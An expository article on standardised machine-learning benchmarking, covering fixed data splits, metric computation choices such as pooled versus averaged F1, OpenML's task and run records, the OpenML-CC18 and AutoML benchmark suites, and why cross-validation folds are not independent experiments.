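# Standardised Benchmarking in Machine Learning: Fixed Data Splits, Shared Protocols and Server-Computed Metrics

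## What a shared benchmark task has to fix

A benchmark in machine learning is a prediction problem that many researchers attempt on the same data, so that they can compare their methods by score. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list its four components: something to predict, a dataset with one part for training and another for evaluation, a measure of performance, and a public ranking. Researchers usually judge a model by training it on some examples and counting its mistakes on others. The count depends on the model, but also on how they split the examples and what they treat as a mistake, so published scores can be used to compare two methods only if both were tested with the same split and the same definition of a mistake.

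Published accuracies on the same dataset are often not comparable. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) examined a public collection of children's chest X-rays on which many teams have trained models to detect pneumonia. It argues that two of the published accuracies measure different things and so cannot be used to rank the methods. *An Efficient Deep Learning Approach to Pneumonia Classification in Healthcare* (Stephen, Sain and colleagues, 2019) reported 0.937, and *Pneumonia detection in chest X-ray images* (Kundu, Das and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.988. From the numbers alone, the later method appears to be five percentage points better. Kundu and colleagues listed both figures in one table of competing methods and concluded that their own method had outperformed all the others.

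The collection has an official split of 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 test images, but neither paper used it. Stephen and colleagues pooled all 5,856 images and re-split them into 3,722 for training and 2,134 for validation, with no separate test set. They tried five image sizes, got validation accuracies between 0.923 and 0.937, and proposed the size with the highest accuracy. Kundu and colleagues also pooled the images but split them into five parts, testing on each part after training on the other four. Their 0.988 is the mean of five accuracies that range from 0.980 to 0.997. They had compared 19 combinations of three neural networks, and they reported the same accuracy they had used to choose the best one.

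Even a program that always answers "pneumonia" gets different scores on the two sets of images. Its accuracy is about 0.73 on the pooled images and 0.625 on the official test images, because those are the proportions that show pneumonia. Vangala and colleagues trained a modern image network that reached an accuracy of 0.858 on the official test images. These results don't show whether it is better or worse than the 2019 network, because nobody has tested both on the same images.

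The pooled images may also have been easier to classify because of differences in how the files were stored or processed. Vangala and colleagues trained a model only on file properties, such as image dimensions, file size and compression settings. On the official training images, it separated sick from healthy children almost perfectly, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.992. On the official test images, its balanced accuracy fell to 0.496, which is chance level. Someone had evidently stored or processed the two groups of training images differently. Pooling and reshuffling the images puts these differences in both the new training set and the new test set, so a network could use them to score well, although the experiment doesn't show that either of the earlier networks did.

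### Data, splits and tuning

Most of the benchmarks that fix these matters carefully use tables, with one row per case, such as a loan applicant, and one column per recorded property. The model must predict one column, the target attribute, such as whether the applicant repaid. The problem is classification if the target is a category and regression if it is a number. The model learns from the training rows, which include the target, and then predicts the target for the test rows, where it is withheld.

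A split is a fixed assignment of rows to training and test sets. The simplest is a holdout, a single set of rows kept out of training. It takes little compute, but the score depends on which rows happened to land in it. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the rows into k parts, called folds, and tests on each fold in turn after training on the rest, so each row is used for testing exactly once. Some researchers also call a plain holdout "cross-validation", according to *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018). Even the term "10-fold cross-validation" doesn't specify which rows went into which fold, so for a shared task somebody has to publish the assignment itself.

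Stratified cross-validation keeps the proportion of each class roughly equal across folds. This matters most when one class is rare. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the example of 120 rows, 20 of them positive. A random holdout of 15% contains 18 rows and on average three positives, but an unlucky draw may contain only one. A model that always predicts "negative" would then have an accuracy of 17/18, or 94.4%.

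Nearly every learning method has hyperparameters, which are settings the researcher chooses before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. Tuning means trying different values and keeping those that score best on validation data. If the validation rows are also the test rows, the best score is too high on average, because the search favours settings that happen to suit those rows. In the pneumonia papers, the choice of image size and the choice among 19 combinations both carry this risk.

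The standard remedy is to split twice. The outer split produces the reported score. Inside each outer training set, the researcher makes further, inner splits and uses only those to choose settings. *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2023) assigns every decision that depends on the data to the inner level, including which columns to keep, and leaves the outer level for assessment alone. The price is computing time. With $K_o$ outer folds, $K_i$ inner folds and $m$ candidate settings, the number of models to train is

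$$K_o\,(K_i\,m + 1).$$

Ten outer folds, five inner folds and 20 candidates already require 1,010 trainings for one method on one dataset. A benchmark that fixes the outer split does not determine how thoroughly each participant searches inside it.

A baseline is a simple or well-established method whose score helps readers interpret other scores, like the always-"pneumonia" program above. Leakage is information that reaches the model during a test but would not be available in real use, and it usually inflates the score. Baygin and colleagues illustrate it with 60 rows whose labels are random, so no valid method can beat a coin toss. Using all 60 rows to pick the most promising of 10,000 noise columns before cross-validating gives an accuracy of 93.3%. Picking the columns anew within each training set lowers it to 51.7%. A fixed split can make some other forms of leakage permanent.

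### Measures

The evaluation measure, or metric, turns predictions and true answers into a score. Take $n$ test rows, with true value $y_i$ and prediction $\hat{y}_i$ for row $i$. Accuracy is the share of rows that the model gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise. Many classifiers give probabilities rather than bare answers, and log loss grades those. If $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the class that turned out to be true, then

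$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i.$$

Lower is better. A row where the model gave the true class 90% costs about 0.11, and one where it gave 1% costs about 4.6, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many good predictions. For regression the common choice is root mean squared error, which comes out in the units of the target:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\hat{y}_i)^2}.$$

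AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive row higher than a randomly chosen negative row, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, the cut-off above which a score counts as a "yes".

One model can look excellent or mediocre depending on the measure. The network with which Vangala and colleagues got an accuracy of 0.858 also had a balanced accuracy of 0.811 and an AUC of 0.974 on the same test images. It recognised 99.6% of the pneumonia cases but only 62.6% of the healthy children. All these figures are correct, but a paper that reports one of them can't be compared with a paper that reports another.

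A shared task also has to fix how the measure is computed. If the RMSE is 1 on one fold and 3 on another of equal size, the mean is 2, but the RMSE over all the predictions together is about 2.24. BLEU, the standard score in machine translation, counts how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation, and it depends on details such as how the software splits text into tokens. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which such details changed the score by as much as 1.8 points, while the top two systems on one leaderboard were 0.14 points apart. Using the same scoring code for every system removes the problem.

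### Why the test rows should be the same rows

One might think that two random test sets from the same source are as good as one shared set. They are fair on average, but they waste information. Suppose that method A gets 84% of 100 test rows right and method B gets 80%. If each had its own 100 rows, the luck of the draw enters twice, and the standard error of the difference (its typical size of error from that luck) is

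$$\sqrt{\frac{0.84\times 0.16}{100}+\frac{0.80\times 0.20}{100}}\approx 0.054,$$

or 5.4 percentage points. The observed gap of 4 points is smaller than its own standard error.

Now let both methods predict the same 100 rows. Both are right on 77 and both wrong on 13; A alone is right on 7, and B alone on 3. The 90 rows where they agree add nothing to the gap. Score each row as $+1$ if only A is right, $-1$ if only B is right and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.04, as before, but the standard error is now

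$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07+0.03-0.04^2}{100}}\approx 0.031,$$

or 3.1 points. Hard rows tend to be hard for both methods, and sharing the rows cancels that common part.

A gap of 4 points with a standard error of 3.1 is still inconclusive. At these rates, about 240 shared rows would bring the gap to twice its standard error, roughly the customary threshold, while separate test sets would need about 700 rows each. Calculating the smaller error for shared rows requires knowing which rows each method got right. Two accuracies in two papers don't reveal that, so somebody has to keep the predictions.

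The calculation covers only the chance variation from sampling test rows, for two models already trained. Cross-validation complicates it because the training sets of different folds overlap, so the fold scores are not independent. Baygin and colleagues warn against treating the spread among fold scores as if it came from separate experiments.

### Earlier attempts

Common tests are older than the web platforms that now host them. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in the late 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA, after years of unmet promises from the researchers it funded, began to require concrete problems with public training data and unseen evaluation data. The UCI repository, from the same decade, gave researchers a common stock of datasets, but two researchers could download the same file and still choose different splits and measures. Bischl, Casalicchio and colleagues (2017),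 in *OpenML Benchmarking Suites and the OpenML100*, point out that UCI also made no attempt to offer its data in a uniform format or through a programming interface.

Other projects tried to standardise the experiment itself. StatLog, a research project, and MLcomp, an online service, ran many algorithms on many datasets on their own machines. This made the results comparable, but Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues (2014) report in *OpenML* that researchers had to rewrite their code to run there, and that the results were hard to search and reuse. DELVE, a service at the University of Toronto, and MLcomp both let users add datasets and compare results, but Bischl and colleagues report that by 2017 nobody maintained either. OpenML, the online platform both papers describe, lets researchers run experiments on their own machines and share the results through a common site.

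### Three claims that a score may support

Researchers use benchmark results to support three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the scores are comparable, that the comparison is fair, and that the scores predict performance in use.

Scores are comparable when they come from the same data, target, test rows and measure, computed in the same way. Software can enforce this almost completely, far better than a written description can. Mancino, Di Fazio and colleagues (2026), in *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, surveyed 517 papers on systems that recommend items such as films and products. They found papers that used similar names for splits made under different conditions.

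A comparison is even-handed when each method also received similar tuning effort, computing time and care in data preparation. A fixed split does not ensure this. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, gives the rule as "Anything goes on the training set", which allows researchers to spend far longer tuning their own method than the baseline. Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 critical papers from across machine learning and found under-tuned baselines in many fields. In the pneumonia study, eight pretrained networks differed by at most 0.026 in AUC when Vangala and colleagues trained them all in the same way. Whether they retrained the whole network or only its last layer changed the AUC by 0.044 on average. Even when two scores are comparable, readers could therefore credit a network's design with a gain that came from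 how it was trained.

The broadest claim is about performance in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three sufficient conditions for applying a score to new cases from the same source: the test data had no influence on the model, the test rows are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and there are enough of them. Applying the score to other sources, or using it to decide what to deploy, requires further evidence. In the X-ray dataset, a classifier could partly distinguish the official test images from the training images (AUC 0.697, and 0.898 among healthy children), so even these two sets are not draws from one source. Vangala and colleagues therefore do not claim that their results hold at other hospitals. Rerunning the 2019 and 2021 networks on the 624 official test images would make their scores comparable, but a hospital elsewhere would still have to test the better network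 on its own X-rays.

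## OpenML: how a task is defined, run and scored

OpenML replaces the written description of an experiment with records that software can read. Its user guide defines four kinds of record. A *dataset* is a table with an identification number. A *task* combines a dataset with a type of problem, such as classification, a method of evaluation and, if there is something to predict, the target attribute. A *flow* is an implementation of a learning method in a particular software package, such as the random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) in Weka, a Java toolkit. A *run* is one flow, with particular settings, applied to one task.

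OpenML records datasets and tasks separately because one dataset can be used for many tasks. Researchers normally use MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to predict the digit from the pixels, but an OpenML user can also create a task to predict pixel 257 from the digit and the other pixels. *Open science in machine learning* (Vanschoren, Braun and Ong, 2014) describes a typical task as "Predict (target) attribute X of data set Y with maximal predictive accuracy".

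### The task description and the splits file

In Task 1, the model must predict the column "class" in a dataset named "anneal". The data concern annealing, a heat treatment of metals, and date from 1990. The MaRDI portal's *anneal*, an entry in a catalogue of mathematical research data, describes a copy of the table with 898 rows and 39 columns, and notes that the exact meaning of the features and classes is largely unknown. Researchers can still use the data to compare methods, but not knowing what the features and classes mean would make it hard to use the winning model in a steelworks.

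The machine-readable description, OpenML's *Task 1*, is about a page long. Its main parts are these:

| Part of the description | Value in Task 1 |
|---|---|
| Dataset | number 1, "anneal" |
| Target attribute | "class" |
| Evaluation method | stratified cross-validation, 10 folds, 1 repeat |
| Splits | the address of a file |
| Evaluation measure | predictive accuracy |
| Required upload | for each test row: repeat, fold, row number, predicted class, and the model's confidence in the classes |

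The task description specifies an evaluation measure mainly so that researchers who tune their models know which score to optimise. The server also computes many other measures. The description has a field for a cost matrix, which would make some mistakes count for more than others. Task 1 leaves this field empty, and according to OpenML's *tasks*, the reference page for the Python client, the current code stops with an error if a classification task includes a cost matrix.

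The splits file assigns each row to training or test, information the UCI repository lacked. Each line contains a row number, a repeat number and a fold number, all counted from zero, and the word TRAIN or TEST. With ten folds and one repeat, a row in the test set of fold 3 has one TEST line, for that fold, and nine TRAIN lines, for the others. A table of 898 rows therefore produces 8,980 lines, 898 of them marked TEST. Listing the rows gives the same folds in every programming language, whereas a shorter recipe such as "ten stratified folds, random seed 42" would produce different folds in programs with different random number generators.

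The repeat number matters when a task runs the whole cross-validation several times with new random folds. With five repeats of two folds, each row is a test row five times, so a prediction cannot be scored without both its repeat and fold numbers. Some tasks measure how the score grows with the amount of training data, and their files have a fifth entry for the training sample size.

OpenML generates the splits from the number of folds and repeats, and stratifies them by default for classification. Because participants don't draw their own folds, they can't redraw them until the score looks good.

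### From training to a stored run

Researchers train models on their own computers. The client software, available for Python, R and Java among other languages, downloads the table and the splits file. It trains a separate model for each of the ten folds, which gives one prediction for every row in the table. The researcher uploads these predictions with the task number, the flow number and the settings.

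Vanschoren and colleagues also provided a flag for recording whether the settings are the defaults, one point in a systematic sweep, or the result of tuning inside the run. The user also supplies running times and hardware details. Task 1 does not define inner splits, so each researcher decides how to tune within the 90% of rows available for training.

OpenML's *Run 196612* (2015) is an upload for Task 1. Its flow is Weka's support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between classes. The record gives the flow's version and settings, including a value of 0.01 for the parameter that controls how far each training row's influence reaches.

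Once a run arrives, the server compares its predictions with the true classes. OpenML's *Supervised Classification on anneal*, the page of a related task with 5,745 runs, lists the results for each run. One run has a predictive accuracy of 0.9254, meaning it correctly classified 831 of 898 rows. The server also computed an AUC of 0.9415, an F-measure of 0.9251 and about a dozen other figures from the same predictions. Another run has no scores because its method could not handle a target with more than two classes and the server never received the required output files.

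Vanschoren and colleagues make an exception to server-side evaluation for extremely large datasets. Since uploading every prediction may be impractical, users can compute the scores themselves and submit them. These scores are no better verified than those reported in a paper.

For ordinary tasks, the server stores the individual predictions along with the scores, so anyone can compare two methods row by row and use the smaller standard error that applies when both are tested on the same rows. OpenML's *Evaluation Engine*, the documentation for the scoring software, describes a command that lists the test rows predicted wrongly in all of several runs on one task. A researcher could use it to look for mislabelled rows, or for rows whose labels cannot be predicted from the available columns.

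### One scoring code and two values of F1

Having a server calculate scores is almost unnecessary for accuracy, but it is useful for measures such as F1 (also called the F-measure), which leave open choices that most papers never mention.

F1 is popular where one class is rare. Call the rare class positive. Precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, recall is the share of the true positives that the model finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. In terms of true positives ($TP$), false positives ($FP$) and false negatives ($FN$),

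$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Cross-validation with $k$ folds produces $k$ sets of these counts. One can calculate F1 in each fold and average, or add up the counts and calculate F1 once:

$$F_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} F_1^{(i)}, \qquad F_{\text{pool}} = \frac{2\sum_i TP_i}{2\sum_i TP_i + \sum_i FP_i + \sum_i FN_i}.$$

Suppose that methods A and B predict the same 100 rows, in two folds of 50 rows with five positives each:

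| Method | Fold | TP | FN | FP | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0.40 |
| A | pooled | 10 | 0 | 15 | 0.57 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.67 |
| B | pooled | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.67 |

A scores higher than B when scores are averaged over folds (0.70 against 0.67) but lower when the same predictions are pooled (0.57 against 0.67). This happens because all 15 of A's false alarms fall in one fold, and averaging limits their effect to that fold's half of the score. Accuracy is 85% for A and 92% for B with either method.

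Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found differences of this size with a real classifier. They trained a support vector machine to recognise a text category with 15 positives among 1,504 documents, using four folds. The average of the four F1 values was 69%, and the pooled value was 58%. Averaging precision and recall over the folds before combining them gave 73%. In another example, the classifier made no positive predictions in one fold, so precision there was undefined. Counting that fold as zero gave an average of 67%, skipping it gave 89%, and pooling gave 77%. Pooling produced the lowest figure in the first example and the middle one in the second, so a reader cannot convert one kind of F1 into another by a fixed correction.

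In an informal survey of dozens of articles, Forman and Scholz found that the methods varied and that most articles did not say which one they used. They recommend pooling the counts, because every other method was biased in their experiments, especially when positives were rare. *Data Leakage and Evaluation Issues in Micro-Expression Analysis* (2022) recalculated the F1 of one network that recognises fleeting facial expressions and found that averaging over folds made the network look significantly worse, but leakage was the more common problem in that field.

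For AUC the advice is the reverse, to average the AUCs of the folds rather than pool their predictions. AUC depends on the order of the scores, and each fold's model has its own scale. If the model for fold 0 gives every positive 0.9 and every negative 0.6, and the model for fold 1 gives 0.5 and 0.2, both rank their own rows perfectly and the average AUC is 1. Sorting all the rows together puts the positives of fold 1 below the negatives of fold 0, and with equal numbers in each group the AUC drops to 0.75. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" for this reason. It adds that averaging also has drawbacks, because the estimate varies a lot on small datasets and a fold without positives has no AUC.

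Forman and Scholz found two ways of computing AUC in Weka 3.6.1. Its graphical Explorer sorted all folds together, while its Experimenter averaged over folds, so a user could get two AUCs for the same method. OpenML built its original scoring software on Weka's programming interface. OpenML stores both per-fold results and aggregated scores, and anyone who copies an AUC or F-measure from the site into a paper should say which one it is. OpenML's *f_measure* definition page also distinguishes the F-measure of a single class from a weighted average over all classes.

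Even accuracy depends on how it is averaged when folds differ in size. Baygin and colleagues give the example of one fold with 10 rows and 90% accuracy and another with 90 rows and 80% accuracy. The average over folds is 85%, while the pooled accuracy is 81%. They regard the first figure as describing a random fold and the second a random row, and the first can be the right one when, for example, each fold is a hospital and every hospital should count equally. Using the same scoring code for every run on a task ensures that accuracy is always averaged the same way, though it doesn't establish which way is better.

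### What an uploaded score does not prove

These guarantees cover only the arithmetic. The test labels on OpenML are public, because they are in the same table as the training labels. OpenML's *Tasks*, a tutorial for the Python client, extracts both the training and test targets from the downloaded data in one four-line block of code. A user could copy the 898 true classes into the prediction column and upload them, and the server would correctly compute an accuracy of 1.

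Outright fraud is probably the lesser worry. More often researchers give themselves an advantage without meaning to, and looking back on the platform in *OpenML: Insights from 10 years and more than a thousand papers* (2025), Vanschoren and colleagues name several ways in which shared results can go wrong:

- **Test-set leakage.** A researcher might fill in missing values or choose columns using the whole table before starting the loop over folds. The uploaded predictions look like any others.
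- **Seed selection.** Many methods start from random numbers, so a researcher can repeat the training with different seeds and upload the best run. If the accuracy varies by half a percentage point from seed to seed (as a standard deviation, with a roughly normal spread), the best of 20 seeds will on average be about 0.9 points above the method's typical result.
- **Ill-defined tasks.** The creator of a task may have specified the wrong target, or left in input columns that should not be there. Every participant then gets a comparable score on a meaningless problem.
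- **Optimisation bias.** OpenML displays all runs next to the task, and the top of the list is the best of many attempts on the same test rows. The retrospective advises care with these results for that reason, even when every participant has behaved well.

Rerunning the flow would expose copied labels but not seed selection. If someone downloads the flow and its settings, trains on the TRAIN rows and gets much worse predictions than those in the run, something was wrong with the run. But a selected seed gives the same good result the second time, and there is no record of the 19 discarded runs. Ruling out selection requires test labels that the participants have never seen, as in Kaggle competitions. OpenML's guide says that task creators can supply hidden test sets, but a task like Task 1 has none.

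The retrospective proposes curation as the remedy for ill-defined tasks. Open platforms typically do not formally review data before they go online, so experts select tasks afterwards and publish them as benchmark suites, such as OpenML-CC18. How reliably a suite indicates quality depends on how closely its curators examined the tasks.

### What researchers use it for

The retrospective also includes the most thorough count of how researchers use OpenML. Its authors collected 1,789 papers that cite one of four core OpenML publications, divided them among themselves and filled in a questionnaire for each. After they excluded inaccessible papers, papers in other languages and those from the unfinished year 2025, 1,528 remained. A paper can fall into several categories:

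| Use | Papers | Share of 1,528 | Share of these with a core OpenML contributor as co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used datasets | 1,127 | 73.8% | 11.0% |
| Used benchmark suites | 194 | 12.7% | 27.8% |
| Used stored experimental results | 66 | 4.3% | 28.8% |
| Uploaded experimental data | 27 | 1.8% | 74.1% |
| Uploaded datasets | 23 | 1.5% | 69.6% |
| Only cited OpenML | 319 | 20.9% | 7.2% |

As the last column shows, 20 of the 27 papers that uploaded experimental data had a core contributor among their authors. Of the roughly 1,360 papers without a core contributor, only seven uploaded data, or about 0.5%.

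Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* that the most recent entries on OpenML's task leaderboards are several years old for most datasets. They conclude that researchers do not rely on the leaderboards. They give two tasks as examples but no count. The finding is still plausible, because two of the paper's authors, Purucker and Hutter, have worked with OpenML data for years and it is consistent with the low number of uploads.

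The total number of runs is nevertheless large. Vanschoren and colleagues reported close to 400,000 runs in 2015 and close to 1.7 million in a later paper on the R package. A single automated experiment can produce thousands of runs, so a few contributors can reach such totals.

There is strong evidence that the scores OpenML's server computes do little to make published results comparable. Most papers that use OpenML data upload nothing, so they compute their own scores with whatever convention for F1 or AUC their scripts follow, and the server's common code has no effect on them. OpenML may instead make results comparable mainly through the data and splits that people download.

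The 73.8% is weaker evidence about splits than it appears, because the reviewers counted papers that used datasets, and a dataset does not come with a split. The Python library scikit-learn, for example, has a function that fetches a table from OpenML without any task. Of two well-known benchmarks built from OpenML data, TabZilla reuses the train and test splits of OpenML tasks, while the one by Grinsztajn and colleagues has its own procedure for splitting the data, according to Tschalzev and colleagues. The 194 papers that used suites at least started from tasks with fixed splits, but the review doesn't report how many of the others did.

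Datasets with the same name on OpenML may contain different data. OpenML numbers them as versions in order of upload, even if they are not versions of the same dataset. Tschalzev and colleagues found that this had led Grinsztajn and colleagues to use already preprocessed copies of several datasets instead of the originals. The founding paper shows Task 1 with version 1 of the dataset "anneal", while later documentation for the R package shows version 2. Both give the identification number as 1, which is the number to cite.

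The inference therefore holds for data if papers give the dataset number, and for splits in an unknown fraction of cases. The sample is also biased, since it contains only papers that cite OpenML. The website has about 300,000 unique users a year, and most of them don't have the account needed to upload. The use that the sample misses is therefore likely to be mostly downloads, which would make the server's share even smaller.

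Few papers have uploaded results to OpenML, but more than twice as many have used results stored there. The retrospective describes one study that tested ways of combining several models by reusing stored predictions, which took a fraction of the computation needed to produce them. Others used stored runs to find out which hyperparameters matter most across many datasets. The choices behind the original runs affect the findings of such studies. In the retrospective's own analysis of stored results, the findings depended heavily on how the original researchers had selected the tasks and settings.

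The retrospective gives two reasons why so few people upload to OpenML. Researchers get little credit for publishing results anywhere but in a paper, and OpenML accepts a run only if the user has linked it to an existing task and a registered flow. This requirement makes runs comparable, but it "proves too much for many researchers". Commercial and open-source tools that log an experiment as it happens have proved more practical, although they don't guarantee that anyone can repeat the experiment, and none has a popular public collection of results.

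### Rerunning old experiments

Each OpenML run records the versions of the dataset and flow, the settings and the hardware. Vanschoren and colleagues therefore described runs as "fully reproducible" in 2015, but according to the retrospective ten years later, OpenML cannot by itself guarantee full reproducibility. A flow lists the software it depends on, but that software changes, and new versions cannot always load old models. Different numerical libraries and operating systems can also produce different results.

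A common solution is a container, a package that holds the code together with the exact software it needs. A container that downloads its data from OpenML still fails if the server's interface has changed. For a while, OpenML kept its servers compatible with all old clients, but the volunteers who maintain it found this unsustainable. The alternative described in the retrospective is to pack the data into the container as well. When an experiment can't be rerun, anyone can still rescore its stored predictions with a new measure or compare them row by row with those of a new method.

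The platform depends on donated resources. Leiden University used to provide the servers, and Eindhoven University of Technology does now. Most core contributors are doctoral students and academics who work on OpenML alongside their research. Much of the development happens at week-long meetings several times a year, so the project slowed noticeably during the COVID pandemic. According to the retrospective, a project of this size realistically needs one or a few full-time developers, but research funders rarely pay for such posts.

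OpenML is replacing its old Java scoring software with separate Python services, and it has adopted Parquet, a widely used file format, as its standard for datasets. Its developers worked with Kaggle, Hugging Face and Google Dataset Search to create Croissant, a common format for describing datasets, and are now working to extend it to tasks and evaluations. If that succeeds, other sites could publish splits and measures in a form that any client can read.

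Task 1 is still available, but its dataset no longer has active status. The R package's documentation on CRAN, the central archive for R software, shows the warning a user gets about this when downloading the task. According to OpenML's guide, a dataset can lose its active status when someone finds a severe issue with it. The site then leaves the dataset out of ordinary searches but still lets users download it, so a researcher with the task number can still train on the original folds.

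## OpenML100 and OpenML-CC18: comparing methods over many tasks

A shared task makes two methods comparable on one dataset. Researchers who propose a new method usually want to claim that it works well on many, and if they choose the datasets themselves, they can make an ordinary method look excellent. Suppose two methods are equally good overall, and each wins on 36 of 72 datasets. A paper that reports only ten of its own method's 36 wins would mislead readers even though every score is correct. This can happen without cheating, because researchers who develop a method on a handful of datasets, keeping each change that helps, tend to publish results on those same datasets.

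With a benchmark suite, the inventor of a method does not choose the datasets it is tested on. Without one, even papers from the same year can be impossible to compare. Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022), in *AMLB*, point to three papers on automated machine learning (AutoML), software that picks and tunes learning methods by itself, that appeared at about the same time but used three different collections of datasets. Oh (2026), in *Position*, cites work on time series forecasting in which the selection of datasets alone made a large fraction of methods appear best in class. A suite prevents this only if authors report all of its tasks. Its curators still choose datasets, but before they know which methods will be compared.

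### Which datasets get in

OpenML100, from 2017, was the first such suite on OpenML and contains 100 classification tasks. Its curators accepted datasets with 500 to 100,000 rows and at most 5,000 features, which kept running times manageable. They required the smallest class to have more than 5% as many rows as the largest, because very unbalanced data call for special methods and measures. They also left out datasets with grouped samples, such as several recordings of one speaker. Random folds would split a speaker's recordings between the training and test sets, so a model could score well by recognising the speaker.

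In a revised version of their paper, Bischl and colleagues introduced OpenML-CC18, a suite of 72 classification tasks drawn from the datasets that OpenML had verified by mid-2018. The suite kept the same size limits, but the limit of 5,000 features now also applied after one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical column into one column per category. Every class needed at least 20 rows, enough for two in each of ten test folds. The rules excluded artificial data, time series, subsets of larger datasets, sparse data such as word counts, and datasets without a source or reference. They also excluded two-class problems made from regression or multiclass problems.

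Another change was to exclude datasets so easy that nearly every method gets a perfect score, which makes comparison impossible. CC18 leaves out any dataset that a single column can classify perfectly, or on which a decision tree reaches 100% accuracy in 10-fold cross-validation. Because this filter is based only on trees, it removes tasks that trees solve perfectly but other methods do not, even though these tasks would separate the methods. It also keeps tasks that only a neural network solves perfectly.

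Some datasets in CC18 do not follow the suite's rules. One is "electricity", whose rows are ordered in time. TabArena's curators inspected the CC18 datasets and kept only a few for their later benchmark. Some CC18 tasks are also closely related. Six, whose names begin with "mfeat", use different sets of features to describe the same 2,000 handwritten digits, and another six concern software defects.

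Bischl and colleagues planned to release an updated suite every year, so that researchers would not gradually fit their methods to one list. In 2025 Vanschoren and colleagues still described CC18 as a collection of 72 tasks, alongside newer suites such as OpenML-CTR23 for regression. An unchanged suite lets researchers compare new methods with results from 2018, which is presumably why they keep using it, but it also gives them more years to adapt their methods to its datasets.

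### The AutoML Benchmark adds a time limit

An OpenML task does not limit how long a participant may search for good settings. That makes comparisons of AutoML systems nearly meaningless, since most of them search until their time runs out. Gijsbers and colleagues describe an earlier study that gave one system six hours and another only one. In a second study, one system optimised log loss, but the researchers judged it on a weighted F1 score.

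The AutoML Benchmark consists of two OpenML suites, one of 71 classification tasks and one of 33 regression tasks, and a program that installs each system and runs it under fixed conditions. Each run has a limit of one or four hours on the same type of rented Amazon machine, with eight virtual processors and 32 GB of memory. The benchmark also gives each system the evaluation metric in advance (AUC for two classes, log loss for more than two, and RMSE for regression). The time limits are stored separately from the task definitions so that others can run the same tasks with different limits. AutoML results are therefore comparable only if papers report the task, the time limit and the machine.

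Systems that crash or exceed the time limit also leave results missing. One earlier study chose its 15-minute limit so that most tools would return a result on at least 70% of the datasets. If researchers average only the available results, a tool can raise its average by failing on the hard datasets. Gijsbers and colleagues found that failures depended on dataset properties such as size and class imbalance, so they replaced each missing result with that of a constant predictor, which ignores the input columns and always predicts the class proportions or mean of the training data. They considered using a random forest instead, but training one takes considerable time on large datasets, and systems that crashed would have received its score without doing that training.

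The penalty is harsh, so a system's average rank measures reliability as well as accuracy. One configuration of a system called MLJAR produced 284 errors that the benchmark paper attributes to bugs, and just three bugs caused nearly all of them. Fixing those three could change its rank without improving how it learns.

Among the nine systems tested, AutoGluon in its most accurate mode had the best average rank in almost every setting, although its lead over the second-best was generally not statistically significant. It trains a preset list of models, without tuning hyperparameters, and combines them in layers, which makes its predictions extremely slow. The results don't show which part of this design explains its lead, because the systems differ in many ways at once. Giving the systems four hours instead of one improved most of them only slightly. Gijsbers and colleagues left another system,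 Auto-sklearn 2, out of the ranking because its developers had built it with information from many of the benchmark's datasets.

### Ten folds are not ten experiments

When is a lead statistically significant? Take first a single task on which two methods have run with the same ten folds. Because the folds are fixed, a researcher can subtract one method's score from the other's in each fold and get $k = 10$ differences with mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$. The usual paired t-test then computes

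$$t = \frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{1/k}}$$

and treats the ten differences as independent observations. They are not. Each training set contains 90% of the rows, so any two training sets have eight ninths of their rows in common. A few odd rows that happen to favour one method are in the training data of nearly every fold.

A simple model shows how this misleads the test. Let each difference have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two differences have correlation $\rho$. Then the variance of their mean and the expected value of $s^2$ are

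$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\right), \qquad \operatorname{E}[s^2] = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If $\rho$ is positive, the mean is less certain than the test assumes, and the ten scores are closer together than scores from independent experiments would be. Both effects make $t$ too large. The researcher can calculate $s^2$ from the scores, but the same $s^2$ fits a small $\sigma^2$ with a low correlation or a large $\sigma^2$ with a high one. In *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, Bengio and Grandvalet (2004) proved that no estimator of the variance of the mean is unbiased for every distribution of data. They also warned in the 2003 conference version that naive estimators "may grossly underestimate variance".

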